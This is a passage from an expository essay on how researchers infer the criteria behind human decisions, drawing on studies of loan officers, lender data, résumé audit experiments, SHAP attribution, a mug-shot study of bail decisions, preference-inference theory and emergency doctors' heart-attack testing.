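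Liu also reports that the officers used only 25 to 56 of the 205 variables, while 147 were useful for predicting repayment in an outcome model. The officers may have used more than Liu counted. Liu counted the variables that reproduced the predictions of each officer's model, and each model was trained on only one officer's loans. The count could easily have left out a variable that an officer used occasionally or that closely tracked another.

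People who work near the borrower may be more likely to have this kind of knowledge. Jiang, Lee and Maingi (2026), in *Credit Without Proximity*, linked nearly all US mortgage applications to the loan officers who handled them. The recorded facts explained rejections less well when the officer was local. Lenders also rejected local officers' applicants less often (by 0.64 percentage points for home purchases and 2.86 points for refinancing, according to a summary in the UCLA Anderson Review), and the additional loans did not perform worse. If local officers were merely erratic, those loans would probably have defaulted more often, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that local officers have better information.

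It is less clear whose criteria this information affects. Bhutta and colleagues point out that in the American mortgage market, the loan officer helps with the application and a separate underwriting department decides. A local officer may know which documents will satisfy the underwriter. If so, part of the local advantage comes from better files, not from a different judgment of the same file.

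The most direct way to learn what a model lacks is to have people write down their reasons. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied another Chinese lender, where an AI system uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend a decision. A randomly assigned loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and must record the reasons for it. Their notes include the prospects of the business, support from relatives, explanations for lawsuits or odd cash flows, and recommendations from existing clients. Officers improved more on the AI's expected profit when their notes contained this kind of information, though the effect was small.

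However, not all of the officers' departures from the AI's advice reflected criteria. Officers added less value when they came from the same town as the borrower or were working during the busiest hours of the day. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar pattern at a major Chinese bank, where overstretched officers were more likely to reject applicants of low socioeconomic status without a careful review. A model without a measure of workload would give status the same weight on quiet days and busy ones.

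### Policies that nobody holds

Liu fitted a separate model to each officer's decisions, but many researchers have too few decisions per person to do this, so they combine everyone's. The resulting model may not describe how any one person decides, as with the group rule for the conference reviewers.

Pooling records from different lenders can even make it look as if they apply a criterion that none of them uses. Suppose two lenders ignore race, and one denies 5 percent of its applicants while the other denies 25 percent. If 80 percent of white applicants but only 40 percent of Black applicants go to the more lenient lender, and the rest go to the other, 9 percent of white applicants and 17 percent of Black applicants are denied. The combined records show a racial gap of 8 percentage points, which comes entirely from where people applied.

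Bhutta and colleagues guarded against this by comparing people who applied to the same lender. They also estimated a separate racial gap for each of the 100 largest lenders. For each minority group, at least 85 lenders had a gap above zero and at least 10 had a gap of 4 points or more. Some of this spread is sampling error, but an average gap of 1 or 2 points evidently describes many individual lenders poorly.

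Fitting a separate model to each person's decisions is the natural way to test whether a pooled model hides differences between them. This works best when people decide similar cases, as random assignment ensures, because otherwise an officer who handles risky applicants may look harsh. The World Economic Forum (2014) describes a lender that assigned applications at random, where one officer approved more than another at every level of credit quality. Since the officers received similar applicants, the difference must come from the officers themselves. A pooled model would have estimated a standard between theirs and treated their disagreement as noise.

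### Records that an earlier choice has filtered

A decision-maker often sees only the cases that someone else has let through. This can distort a model of the decisions even if the decision-maker is perfectly consistent and the records are accurate.

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. Half have a degree, half have a strong personal recommendation, and the two are unrelated, so 100 people have both and 100 have neither. A recruiter passes on everyone who has at least one of them, which leaves 300. The manager then hires everyone with a recommendation and pays no attention to degrees. If the records include degrees but not recommendations, they will look like this:

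| Applicants who reached the manager | Number | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Without a degree | 100 | 100 | 100% |

The recruiter let applicants without a degree through only if they had a recommendation. In a model trained on these records, a degree will therefore appear to halve an applicant's chances with this manager. Among the original 400, exactly half of those with a degree and half of those without one had a recommendation, so the apparent preference would disappear if the manager saw everyone.

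Mortgage lenders may discourage some people from applying, and those people don't appear in data on denials. Exposing this error therefore requires evidence from before the application. Bhutta and colleagues compared the number of credit checks by mortgage lenders with the number of formal applications. Among people with similar credit scores, Black borrowers were somewhat more likely than white borrowers to apply after a credit check, and Hispanic borrowers were somewhat less likely. This is some evidence that lenders were not turning minorities away early on a large scale. But the credit checks covered only people who already had a mortgage, so the comparison could miss discouragement of first-time buyers.

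Sometimes the filter is the decision-maker's own earlier decision. Liu's lender received about 32,000 applications a year and approved about 14,000, and his models predict the size of the approved loans. An officer who always refused applicants with a recent default might give defaults no weight at all in such a model, because none of the remaining borrowers would have one. (Nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which causes separate problems for outcome models.)

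### Hiring records and invented applications

Jeffrey Dastin's Reuters article *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) draws on interviews with five people familiar with the project. In 2014, a team at Amazon began building programs to rate applicants from their résumés. It trained them on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The programs marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club, and also marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the programs neutral to those terms but could not rule out that other terms would have a similar effect. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017 and said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

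The penalty for "women's" may show how Amazon's recruiters in general judged applicants, but there are other possible explanations. If the programs learned to favour résumés like those the company usually received, an uncommon word could lose points even if no recruiter held it against anyone. If they learned from who got hired, the word might have been a proxy for applying to more competitive jobs, or one unit of the company might have rejected women while the rest did not. Someone would have to examine the recruiters' decisions to find out, but Dastin's report is about the tool.

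Experiments with invented applications avoid most of these difficulties. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned each résumé a name common among either white or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names.

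Because names were assigned to résumés at random, they could not be systematically related to experience, address or anything else on the page, including things nobody recorded. The name therefore caused the difference in callbacks, apart from sampling error. No amount of extra data on real applicants could establish this as firmly, as the dispute over the Boston mortgages shows.

Bertrand and Mullainathan also varied the quality of the résumés. A better résumé raised the callback rate from about 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names, but only from about 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding ones. So the name may have affected how much the qualifications counted, and a model with one fixed weight for the name and another for résumé quality could not represent that effect.

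Randomising names still leaves several things unsettled:

- A name can suggest social class as well as race, so the experiment shows that the name matters without fully showing what employers read into it.
- The employer may have counted the name against the applicant, or may just have read the résumé less carefully. The name is a criterion in the first case but could be a mere cause in the second.
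- A callback is an early step, and the people who make the final offer may apply different criteria.
- The result is an average over many employers, most of whom received only a few résumés.

Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters addressed the last of these in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) by sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, enough to compare one company with another. Black-sounding names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. These results don't separate individual recruiters, though, and two in the same office may differ as much as Liu's loan officers.

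Researchers can test many versions of the same application more easily on language models than on people, because a recruiter who sees the same résumé under ten names will realise what is happening. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment in which Donald Bowen and colleagues took real loan applications, changed the applicant's race and credit score, and asked language models for a decision. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones.

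Records are still the better guide to how much a criterion contributes to real decisions, so it helps to combine the two methods. A researcher can look for candidate criteria in the records, then vary them at random to see which ones affect decisions.

### What feature attribution explains

A model with hundreds of inputs and no simple list of weights is hard to interpret, so researchers often use feature attribution, which divides a model's prediction among its inputs. One popular method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals a case's inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. The change can depend on the order in which inputs are revealed, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

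For example, the colleague's equation for marks and school fees predicts a rating .566 standard deviations below average for an applicant with average marks and fees one standard deviation above average. If SHAP fills in unrevealed cues without regard to the revealed ones, revealing the average mark leaves the prediction unchanged and revealing the fees lowers it by .566, so SHAP attributes the whole reduction to fees.

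A second version of SHAP fills in hidden cues with values that are typical given the known ones. If it reveals the high fees first, it fills in high marks too, and the prediction stays at the average. Revealing the actual mark, which is only average, then lowers the prediction by .566. In the opposite order, the prediction falls by the same amount when the fees are revealed. Averaging the two orders gives −.283 for the fees and −.283 for the marks. Both versions divide up the equation's prediction correctly by their own rules, but the tutor read the essay and looked at neither cue.

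SHAP describes how a model uses its inputs, so its attributions reflect any mistakes in the model. It would correctly show that the model of the manager who hired on recommendations counts a degree against applicants, and that the pooled model of the two race-blind lenders uses race. It cannot attribute anything to a phone call that is not among the inputs, so it will attribute the call's effect to the fall in cash flow that prompted it. A more accurate attribution method would not help in any of these cases, because SHAP already describes the model accurately.

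Attributions are still useful for deciding what to test. If a chart shows that a model of the tutor's decisions relies heavily on school fees, her colleague has good reason to prepare pairs of files that differ only in the fees and see whether the tutor treats them differently.

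## Finding a criterion nobody had listed: mug shots and bail decisions

The tutor's colleague can test school fees because somebody recorded them. If she favours applicants with neat handwriting but nobody recorded handwriting, neither regression nor SHAP can reveal it, because both use only the cues a researcher thought to include.

Researchers can respond by making the list longer. *Facial Profiling*, for example, links the booking photographs of more than 1,100 convicted felony defendants to their criminal histories and sentences. It reports that attractiveness, a baby-faced appearance, scars and visible tattoos influence how threatening a defendant looks. But researchers had to suspect that each of these features mattered before they could measure it, and a face has far more features than anyone could list.

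In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) first trained a neural network on whole mug shots to predict which defendants would wait for trial in jail, and only then tried to find out what in the mug shots it was using.

### Predicting detention from a face

An American judge usually decides within two days of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision should depend on the risk of flight or rearrest. Ludwig and Mullainathan studied more than 51,000 arrests made between 2017 and early 2020 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. They trained their models on 22,696 cases and tested them on another 9,604, in which 23.3 percent of the defendants stayed in jail. They set aside a further 19,009 cases until a journal had accepted the article, because researchers who try many models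 can end up with one that does well on the test cases by luck. The main results were similar on the cases they had set aside.

One model used court records, including the charge, earlier convictions, age and sex. The other was a neural network that used only the mug shot. Ludwig and Mullainathan measured accuracy with a statistic called the AUC. If we pick one detained and one released defendant at random, the AUC is the probability that the model gives the detained one the higher predicted chance of detention. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The mug shot network scored 0.625, so it would rank five out of eight such pairs correctly. The two models combined scored 0.780.

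The network therefore beat guessing by 0.125 and the combined model beat it by 0.280. The first figure is 45 percent of the second, which is why Ludwig and Mullainathan say that the face accounts for up to nearly half of the predictable variation in decisions. When they used R² instead, the share was 27 percent, because the face alone explained 3 percent of the variation and the combined model explained 11 percent. Even the combined model left most of the variation unexplained. Both shares describe how well the face predicts on its own, and it could add much less to the records, because a face also reveals facts that are in them, such as the defendant's sex.

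The differences between defendants were still large. Judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest face-based predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was only 4.8 points.

Ludwig and Mullainathan then checked whether the network had only rediscovered what people already knew. They had online workers rate the photographs for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists have linked to how people react to faces: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. To cover anything missing from that list, they also showed people pairs of real mug shots and paid them for correctly guessing which defendant the judge had detained. The guesses could draw on anything people noticed in a face, even if they couldn't describe it. People got 51.4 percent right. (The two defendants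 in each pair had the same sex and race and were close in age, which made the task harder than the one behind the network's 0.625.)

Demographics, the four traits and the guesses together explained only 22 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. The rest could have been error, but it helped to predict judges' actual decisions. Without any controls, defendants whose predicted chance of detention was 10 percentage points higher went to jail 7.0 points more often. With all the controls, the difference was still 6.2 points, so the predictions depended on something that was not on the list.

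### Turning a prediction into pictures

The network modeled the judge's decisions, but the researchers could not explain it either. A common way to interpret such networks is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect the prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried this on a network that estimated a person's age. Almost every part of a face changes with age, so the map highlighted almost everything. Saliency maps also don't show the direction of an effect. A map might highlight the jaw without showing whether a wider or a narrower jaw would raise the prediction.

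Ludwig and Mullainathan generated pairs of artificial faces that differed in the predicted chance of detention. They could not do this just by changing a photograph's pixels in whatever direction raised the prediction fastest, because most combinations of pixels are not faces and the image would soon stop looking like one.

To keep the images realistic, they trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, on the mug shots. A GAN consists of two networks that compete. One generates images, and the other tries to distinguish them from real photographs, which forces the first to make more convincing ones. Each generated face corresponds to a list of 512 numbers, and similar lists produce similar faces. Ludwig and Mullainathan's 2023 working paper gives the procedure for making a pair:

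1. Choose a list of numbers at random and generate its face.
2. Calculate which small change to the numbers would raise the predicted chance of detention most.
3. Make the change, generate the new face, and repeat until the prediction is high enough.
4. Go back to the original list and do the same in the opposite direction.

One of the resulting pairs shows two similar white men, one with a 41 percent predicted chance of detention and the other with 13 percent. The two generated images should differ mainly in what affects the prediction, whereas any two real mug shots also differ in many ways unrelated to detention.

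Ludwig and Mullainathan first tried the procedure on age, where they knew the right answer. They asked participants to pick the face that had more of an unnamed feature, and told them after each choice whether they were correct. Participants chose the older face 97.8 percent of the time. When they described the feature, 81.5 percent of their answers mentioned age or hair colour.

The method can reveal a feature only if the GAN can generate it. It can also reveal features outside the face, because the network's input is the whole photograph. Mug shots in this county usually include part of the person's shirt, and some people appear to be wearing jail jumpsuits. A network could learn that jumpsuits are associated with detention, which would not show how judges react to faces. The researchers excluded more than 3,000 arrests of people who were already in jail, which should have removed many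 of the jumpsuits.

### Asking strangers what changed

Ludwig and Mullainathan had people outside the project interpret the pairs. If they had done it themselves, they might have seen their own theories in the pairs, a risk they call the Rorschach test problem.

Fifty-four online participants each saw 50 pairs and guessed which of the two defendants would be detained. They earned money for correct answers and received feedback after every pair. They did little better than chance at first, but were right about 67 percent of the time after 30 pairs. They then described the differences in their own words, and three research assistants who did not know the study's findings sorted the descriptions into categories. Nearly 40 percent had described how well-groomed the person was. Participants who had seen mostly different pairs still tended to give this answer.

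Participants might have agreed only because they shared a stereotype of what a jailed person looks like, so Ludwig and Mullainathan had 343 other workers rate nearly 33,000 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. Defendants with higher ratings had lower predicted chances of detention, and judges also detained them less often.

The researchers then looked for a second feature while holding grooming fixed. They matched each detained defendant in the training data with a released defendant who had the same grooming and skin tone, then trained a new network on the matched cases. Grooming could not help this network predict detention, so it had to use other features. Keeping a computer's estimate of grooming constant while altering a face would not have worked, because small errors in the estimate would build up over hundreds of steps.

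Another 52 participants described the differences between faces generated with the new network, and about 22 percent of their comments referred to how heavy or full the face was. Judges detained heavy-faced defendants less often. The table compares the gaps in detention rates, with the group detained more often listed first.

| Defendants compared | Gap in detention rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
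| Highest and lowest quarters of the network's predictions | 20.4 |
| Men and women | 10.2 |
| Least and most heavy-faced quarters | 7.0 |
| Least and most well-groomed quarters | 5.5 |
| Arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes | 4.8 |

The violent category includes minor assaults as well as serious ones, so it is a crude measure of how serious a case is. This makes the apparent power of the facial features in the last row less surprising.

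The evidence is also stronger for heavy-facedness than for grooming. Defendants whose faces were one standard deviation heavier had a detention rate 2.8 percentage points lower, and this gap hardly changed when Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for everything else they had measured. For grooming, the gap was 2.0 points, but the same controls roughly halved it and left it borderline statistically significant. Well-groomed people also tend to look more competent and attractive, so it is hard to tell how much of the association is due to grooming itself.

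### What the names leave out

Much of what the network had found was still unidentified after grooming and heavy faces had been named. Together with all the known features, those two explained only 27 percent of the variation in the network's predictions. The named features also predicted judges' decisions much less accurately than the network did. They explained 2.2 percent of the variation in those decisions, and adding the network's prediction raised this to 3.9 percent. Ludwig and Mullainathan point out that the procedure could continue, with each round holding the earlier features fixed, but they stopped after two rounds.

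A name can also cover several features. When participants described the first set of faces, their most common words included "shaved", "moustache", "scruffy" and "cleaner". The research assistants reasonably put such answers under grooming, but the network may have responded mostly to facial hair, which well-groomed men can also have. The second set of answers included "wider", "rounded", "jaw" and "body", which could refer to weight or bone structure.

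The workers who rated the real photographs did not agree closely about grooming either. Two people's ratings of the same photograph correlated only .14. Averaging reduces this problem. Each test photograph had about eleven ratings, and by the standard formula, two such averages would correlate at about .64. That is high enough to detect a relationship, but the remaining random error would make grooming look less important than it is.

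Heavy-facedness still helped to predict judges' decisions after Ludwig and Mullainathan had accounted for the network's prediction, so the human raters must have noticed something relevant that the network had missed or measured badly. The name therefore suggests a hypothesis about judges that researchers can test separately, even if it does not match what the network computes.

### Does appearance change the decision?

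The results so far are correlations, and they may partly reflect whether defendants could pay bail rather than how judges responded to their appearance. Ludwig and Mullainathan counted defendants as detained if they did not leave jail within three days. This includes people whom a judge was willing to release on bail but who could not pay. Poor defendants may look less well-groomed and also be less able to raise the money. Grooming would then predict detention even if every judge ignored it.

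The judge also has information that the network lacks, such as the police report and what the lawyers say at the hearing. Someone who was drunk or fighting when the police arrived may look dishevelled in the photograph, but the judge may be responding to the police report.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tested several explanations of this kind. They controlled for whether the charge involved drugs and for how mentally ill, poor and baby-faced the person looked to raters. Both features still predicted decisions. But a rater's impression of someone's wealth is only a rough guide to whether that person can pay bail, so these controls do not rule out the explanation based on money.

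Random assignment avoids such problems, as it did with the names on invented résumés. Ludwig and Mullainathan recruited 1,000 online participants to act as judges. Participants saw pairs of invented defendants, each with an artificial face, a charge and a criminal record, and chose which one to detain. They first practised on 15 real pairs with feedback, then had five minutes to decide up to 45 more. For half the participants, a computer had altered the faces so that one defendant in each pair, picked at random, looked better groomed than the other. For the other half, one defendant looked heavier-faced, again picked at random.

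Participants were more likely to detain the less well-groomed defendant, by 1.3 percentage points (p = .055), and the less heavy-faced one, by 1.9 points (p < .01). (One sentence in the working paper's appendix gives the opposite direction, but its introduction and the published article both give the direction reported here.) The participants never met the defendants, so the effect cannot come from well-groomed people speaking more confidently in court. It could still come from other aspects of appearance, because altering one feature of a face unavoidably changes others a little.

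The effects of appearance in the experiment were small. The faces in a heavy-facedness pair differed by 4.4 standard deviations on average, but this changed participants' choices by only 1.9 percentage points. By comparison, participants were 31 percentage points more likely to detain a defendant whose charge and record put them in the riskiest tenth than one in the safest tenth. In the court data, a difference of just one standard deviation in heavy-facedness was associated with a difference of 2.8 percentage points in detention. The experimental and court figures are not directly comparable, because participants had to detain one defendant from every pair. Still, if appearance had the same effect in court as in the experiment, it would probably explain only a small part of the correlation in the court data.

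The participants were not judges either. They worked quickly, nobody went to jail as a result of their choices, and they earned a bonus for picking the defendant whom a statistical model rated as riskier. A judge who has seen thousands of defendants might pay more or less attention to appearance than they did.

Later papers do not always describe the study accurately. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) correctly says that the generated pairs isolate facial characteristics that influence the algorithm's decisions. But *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) says that Ludwig and Mullainathan explore how altered faces affect judicial decisions, although no judge saw an altered face.

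*Visual Polarization Measurement* uses generated images differently, adding a feature chosen in advance, a smile, to neutral photographs of Donald Trump. It also mentions work by Athey and colleagues, who altered smiles in profile pictures to study their effects on a micro-lending site. This approach is good for testing a feature that someone already has in mind, while Ludwig and Mullainathan's is meant to find features nobody has thought of. Researchers could use the two in sequence, first finding a feature with the network's help and then showing judges faces that differ only in that feature.

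Other studies make it more plausible that looks matter in court. *Justice Isn't Blind* analyses more than 3,000 votes by US federal judges and finds that more attractive attorneys were more likely to win a judge's vote, even after accounting for experience and financial resources. The study did not assign attractiveness at random. *Jurors Recommend Death Penalty Based on Looks* (Shea, 2023) describes four experiments at Columbia University with 1,400 volunteers, which found that people use facial appearance in sentencing decisions. Features such as downturned lips and a heavy brow make people look untrustworthy but do not indicate their character. Neither study tests whether grooming or a heavy face affects who gets bail.

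Ludwig and Mullainathan's court data come from one county, where a magistrate holds the first hearing and defendants who are not released see a judge the next day. The data cannot be separated by hearing or by decision-maker, so the network models the combined result of many people's choices. Some judges may respond strongly to a defendant's appearance while others ignore it. Data from a second county would show whether the features matter elsewhere, and data on individual judges would show whose decisions they affect.

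### A tacit criterion or only an influence?

Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to detain. The staff mentioned criminal records, judges' misunderstandings of the law and their failure to appreciate the circumstances that lead to a criminal record. Apart from race, nobody mentioned a defendant's appearance. After looking at pairs of real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

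Yet these practitioners were good at guessing which defendant in a pair the judge had detained. Their 360 guesses explained 1.7 percent of the variation in decisions, the same as the network's predictions for those cases. Together, the two explained 3.4 percent. Combining them would have added almost nothing if both had reflected the same information. The practitioners had apparently learned to see something in defendants' faces that the network had not detected, and they may not have been able to say what it was.

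Fifteen people are too few to represent the profession, and they worked for the defence. Their answers suggest that the two features are new to people who watch judges at work, but judges could be aware of a preference that defence lawyers have never noticed, and only a study of judges could settle whether they are.

Even if further research showed that grooming affects judges' decisions, it would be a criterion only if judges treated it as counting for or against release. A judge might take a dishevelled appearance as a sign of an unstable life, and therefore of someone who may not come back to court. Grooming would then be a cue for a familiar criterion, the risk of flight. The judge might use such cues without being able to list them, like Polanyi's physician recognising a disease. (Whether untidy defendants are in fact more likely to miss court is a separate question, which requires an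 outcome model to answer.) Alternatively, a tidy defendant might put the judge in a better mood, so that the same arguments from the lawyer sound more convincing. In that case grooming would be a mere influence, like cloud cover in the admissions study.

A heavy face is harder to regard as a criterion. Few judges would give it as a reason to release someone, and it isn't obvious what they would think it indicates. It might make a person look harmless, but a baby-faced appearance, the most familiar version of that idea, did not explain the result. If a heavy face affects judges' decisions at all, it seems more likely, on present evidence, that they don't notice its influence.

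Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest two ways to test whether a defendant's appearance affects decisions in real courts. Researchers could compare video hearings in which the defendant appears on a larger or smaller screen, or give some defendants a chance to tidy up before they see the judge. If either experiment found an effect, it still wouldn't show whether judges treat appearance as a reason.

Giving judges an innocent explanation for a defendant's appearance could help distinguish a criterion from an influence. Suppose the police report says that officers got the defendant out of bed at five in the morning. A judge who treats untidiness as evidence of an unstable life now has a good reason to disregard it. If untidy defendants fared worse than tidy ones only when the report left out this explanation, that would be evidence that the judge had been using grooming as a sign of something relevant.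 If they fared equally badly either way, grooming would look more like an influence than a criterion.

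## Telling a value from a mistaken belief: evidence from medicine and bail

A judge may jail untidy defendants because she mistakenly believes they are more likely to miss court. Evidence about who turns up could then change her decisions. It would make no difference to a judge who knows that untidy defendants turn up as often as anyone else and wants to jail them anyway.

The same ambiguity arises in medicine. Suppose an emergency doctor rarely tests older patients for a heart attack. She may think that they are unlikely to be having one, or that treatment would do them little good, or she may give their benefit less weight than a younger patient's. Suppose also that she orders the test whenever

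chance of a heart attack × benefit of treatment × weight on this patient's benefit

comes to more than 1, which is the cost of the test in the same units. The table shows her reasoning about a younger patient, and three kinds of reasoning about an older one.

| Patient | Chance | Benefit | Weight | Product | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | .10 | 20 | 1 | 2.0 | Test |
| Older, if she thinks a heart attack unlikely | .04 | 20 | 1 | 0.8 | No test |
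| Older, if she thinks treatment would help less | .10 | 8 | 1 | 0.8 | No test |
| Older, if she gives the patient's benefit less weight | .10 | 20 | .4 | 0.8 | No test |

Age would have the same negative weight in a model of her decisions in all three cases. It is a criterion in its own right only in the last row. In the other two, she uses age to judge something else she cares about, and her judgment may be right or wrong. Figures on heart attacks in older people could correct a mistake about the chance, and clinical trials could correct a mistake about the benefit, but neither would give a doctor who values older patients' lives less a reason to change.

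### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They were writing about computer systems that try to learn what people want by watching what they do. In their framework, a reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. A planner p turns those values into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's biases and errors. The behaviour, π, is the result of applying one to the other:

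p(R) = π

An observer who knows the behaviour π still doesn't know the reward function or the planner that turns it into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in their first theorem that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

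Here are four accounts of a doctor who tests her younger patients and not her older ones:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To catch heart attacks | Chooses what seems best, but underestimates older patients' risk |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine of testing the young and not the old |
| To test the young and not the old, for its own sake | Always chooses what she values most |
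| To test the old and not the young, for its own sake | Always chooses what she values least |

The third account assigns a value of 1 to testing a younger patient and to not testing an older one, and 0 to the alternatives. Choosing the higher value every time reproduces her behaviour exactly. The fourth account changes each 1 to −1 and has her choose the lower value. Watching her for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

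A preference for simple explanations seems to favour the last three accounts, although most people would dismiss them as contrived and expect such a preference to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the contrived ones need almost nothing more. A sensible account also has to specify how badly the doctor misjudges risk, and for which patients.

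Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step but do not prove it. They do prove that, for any reasonable programming language, reversing both the goals and the planner gives an account of about the same length. We therefore cannot use simplicity to determine even whether the doctor wants to catch heart attacks or miss them.

An answer requires assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Two such assumptions give definite but conflicting answers about the doctor. If her beliefs about the older patient are accurate, she puts the chance at .10 and the benefit at 20, so her refusal to test implies that she gives the patient a weight below .5. If she instead values all patients equally and is right about the benefit, the same refusal implies that she puts the chance below .05.

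Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions of this kind, because people often agree about what others want. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls a bet from Bob, whose confidence suggests that he holds the one hand that could beat hers. She may want the money and believe, based on the odds, that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his is better. We could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. That would remove the uncertainty about her beliefs, but we would still have to assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

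### Checking doctors against outcomes

Data on what happened to patients can serve a similar purpose. A researcher can train an outcome model to estimate each patient's risk, find where doctors' decisions depart from those estimates, and check whether the patients' later health supports the doctors' decisions or the model's estimates.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, did this with 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. They left out patients aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer, for whom invasive treatment might be unsuitable. Doctors tested for a blocked artery after 2.9 percent of visits, by stressing the heart or passing an instrument into the arteries. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if the patient went on to have a stent or open-heart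 surgery, as 14.6 percent of tested patients did.

Their outcome model predicted a test's result from 16,405 facts the hospital had on record when the patient arrived. They then sorted patients outside the training data by predicted risk. Testing cost about $46,000 per year of life gained among the fifth of tested patients with the highest predicted risk, and about $1.35 million among the fifth with the lowest. By the common standard of $150,000 per year of life, testing looked worthwhile on average, at just under $90,000, but 62 percent of the tests were not worth their cost.

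Excessive testing alone is weak evidence of a mistaken belief. A doctor who earns money from each test, or who fears missing a heart attack, may knowingly test low-risk patients. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model of the decision, such motives lower the level of risk at which the doctor orders a test. A lower threshold can explain excessive testing, but only a mistaken view of who is at risk can also explain why the same doctors leave high-risk patients untested.

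### The patients nobody tested

Even in the group with the highest predicted risk, doctors tested only 38.3 percent of patients, and nobody knows what tests on the rest would have found. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes get recorded. Test results exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test, just as records of whether defendants turned up for trial exist only for those whom judges released.

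The outcome model's predictions are an unreliable substitute for the missing results of untested patients. The model was trained mainly on tested patients, and doctors had reasons for testing them that the records don't contain. In the data set aside for checking, 266 tests were positive. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had passed over would have found another 2,738 positives, which is implausible.

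Mullainathan and Obermeyer found part of the reason. Doctors often had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but the main model did not use it. When the researchers added the ECGs for patients who had one, predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. Doctors had evidently made good use of information the model lacked, as the Chinese loan officers did.

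Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and later diagnoses of heart damage among untested patients over the next 30 days. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2 percent. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1 percent, so the doctors were generally right not to test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also sorted these patients into ten risk groups, using the cut-offs that divided tested patients into tenths. The rate was 15.6 percent in the highest-risk group, which held only 0.15 percent of the untested patients. Rates were clearly above 2 percent in the top four groups, which together held 6.9 percent.

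These figures show that the patients were at risk, but the doctors may have recognised this and judged them too frail for treatment. That is the second explanation for the doctor who rarely tests older patients, and it need not involve a mistake. However, anyone with a suspected heart attack should get an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and guides care even for patients who cannot have surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at high-risk patients who had received neither the main tests nor an ECG. The rate of serious events among these patients was still 4.3 percent, so doctors seem to have missed the danger in at least some cases.

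The most direct evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some teams tested more than others, and which team a patient saw depended on when they arrived. Patients on different shifts were alike in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease, apart from a very small difference in predicted risk. For the average patient, arriving on a shift that tested more had no detectable effect on later health. For patients in the highest-risk group, arriving on the shifts that tested most rather than least lowered the chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third.

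This comparison doesn't require guessing the results of tests that nobody ordered, but it applies only to patients whom some shift teams would test and others would not. It cannot show whether testing would help patients whom every team would leave untested, perhaps for good reasons.

Whether wasteful testing comes from a motive or a mistake affects how to reduce it. If doctors ordered wasteful tests only for the money, paying them less for testing should remove those tests first. But the shifts that tested least cut back on tests for everyone, including the highest-risk patients. They tested 5.8 percent of that group, compared with 32.3 percent on the shifts that tested most.

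### Too much weight on chest pain

What did the doctors get wrong? Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of outcome models using different numbers of variables. The one that best predicted test results used 224, but the one that best matched doctors' decisions to test used only 49. The extra information in the larger model helped to predict who had a blockage and did not help to predict whom doctors tested. Doctors weighted most of the 49 variables roughly in line with their actual importance. (The particular 49 mean little, because many medical facts go together and the method chooses among them somewhat arbitrarily.)

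Dawes argued that simple formulas beat people who try to be too subtle, but these doctors seem to have judged too simply. The findings may differ because modern outcome models can use many weak cues that earlier equations could not.

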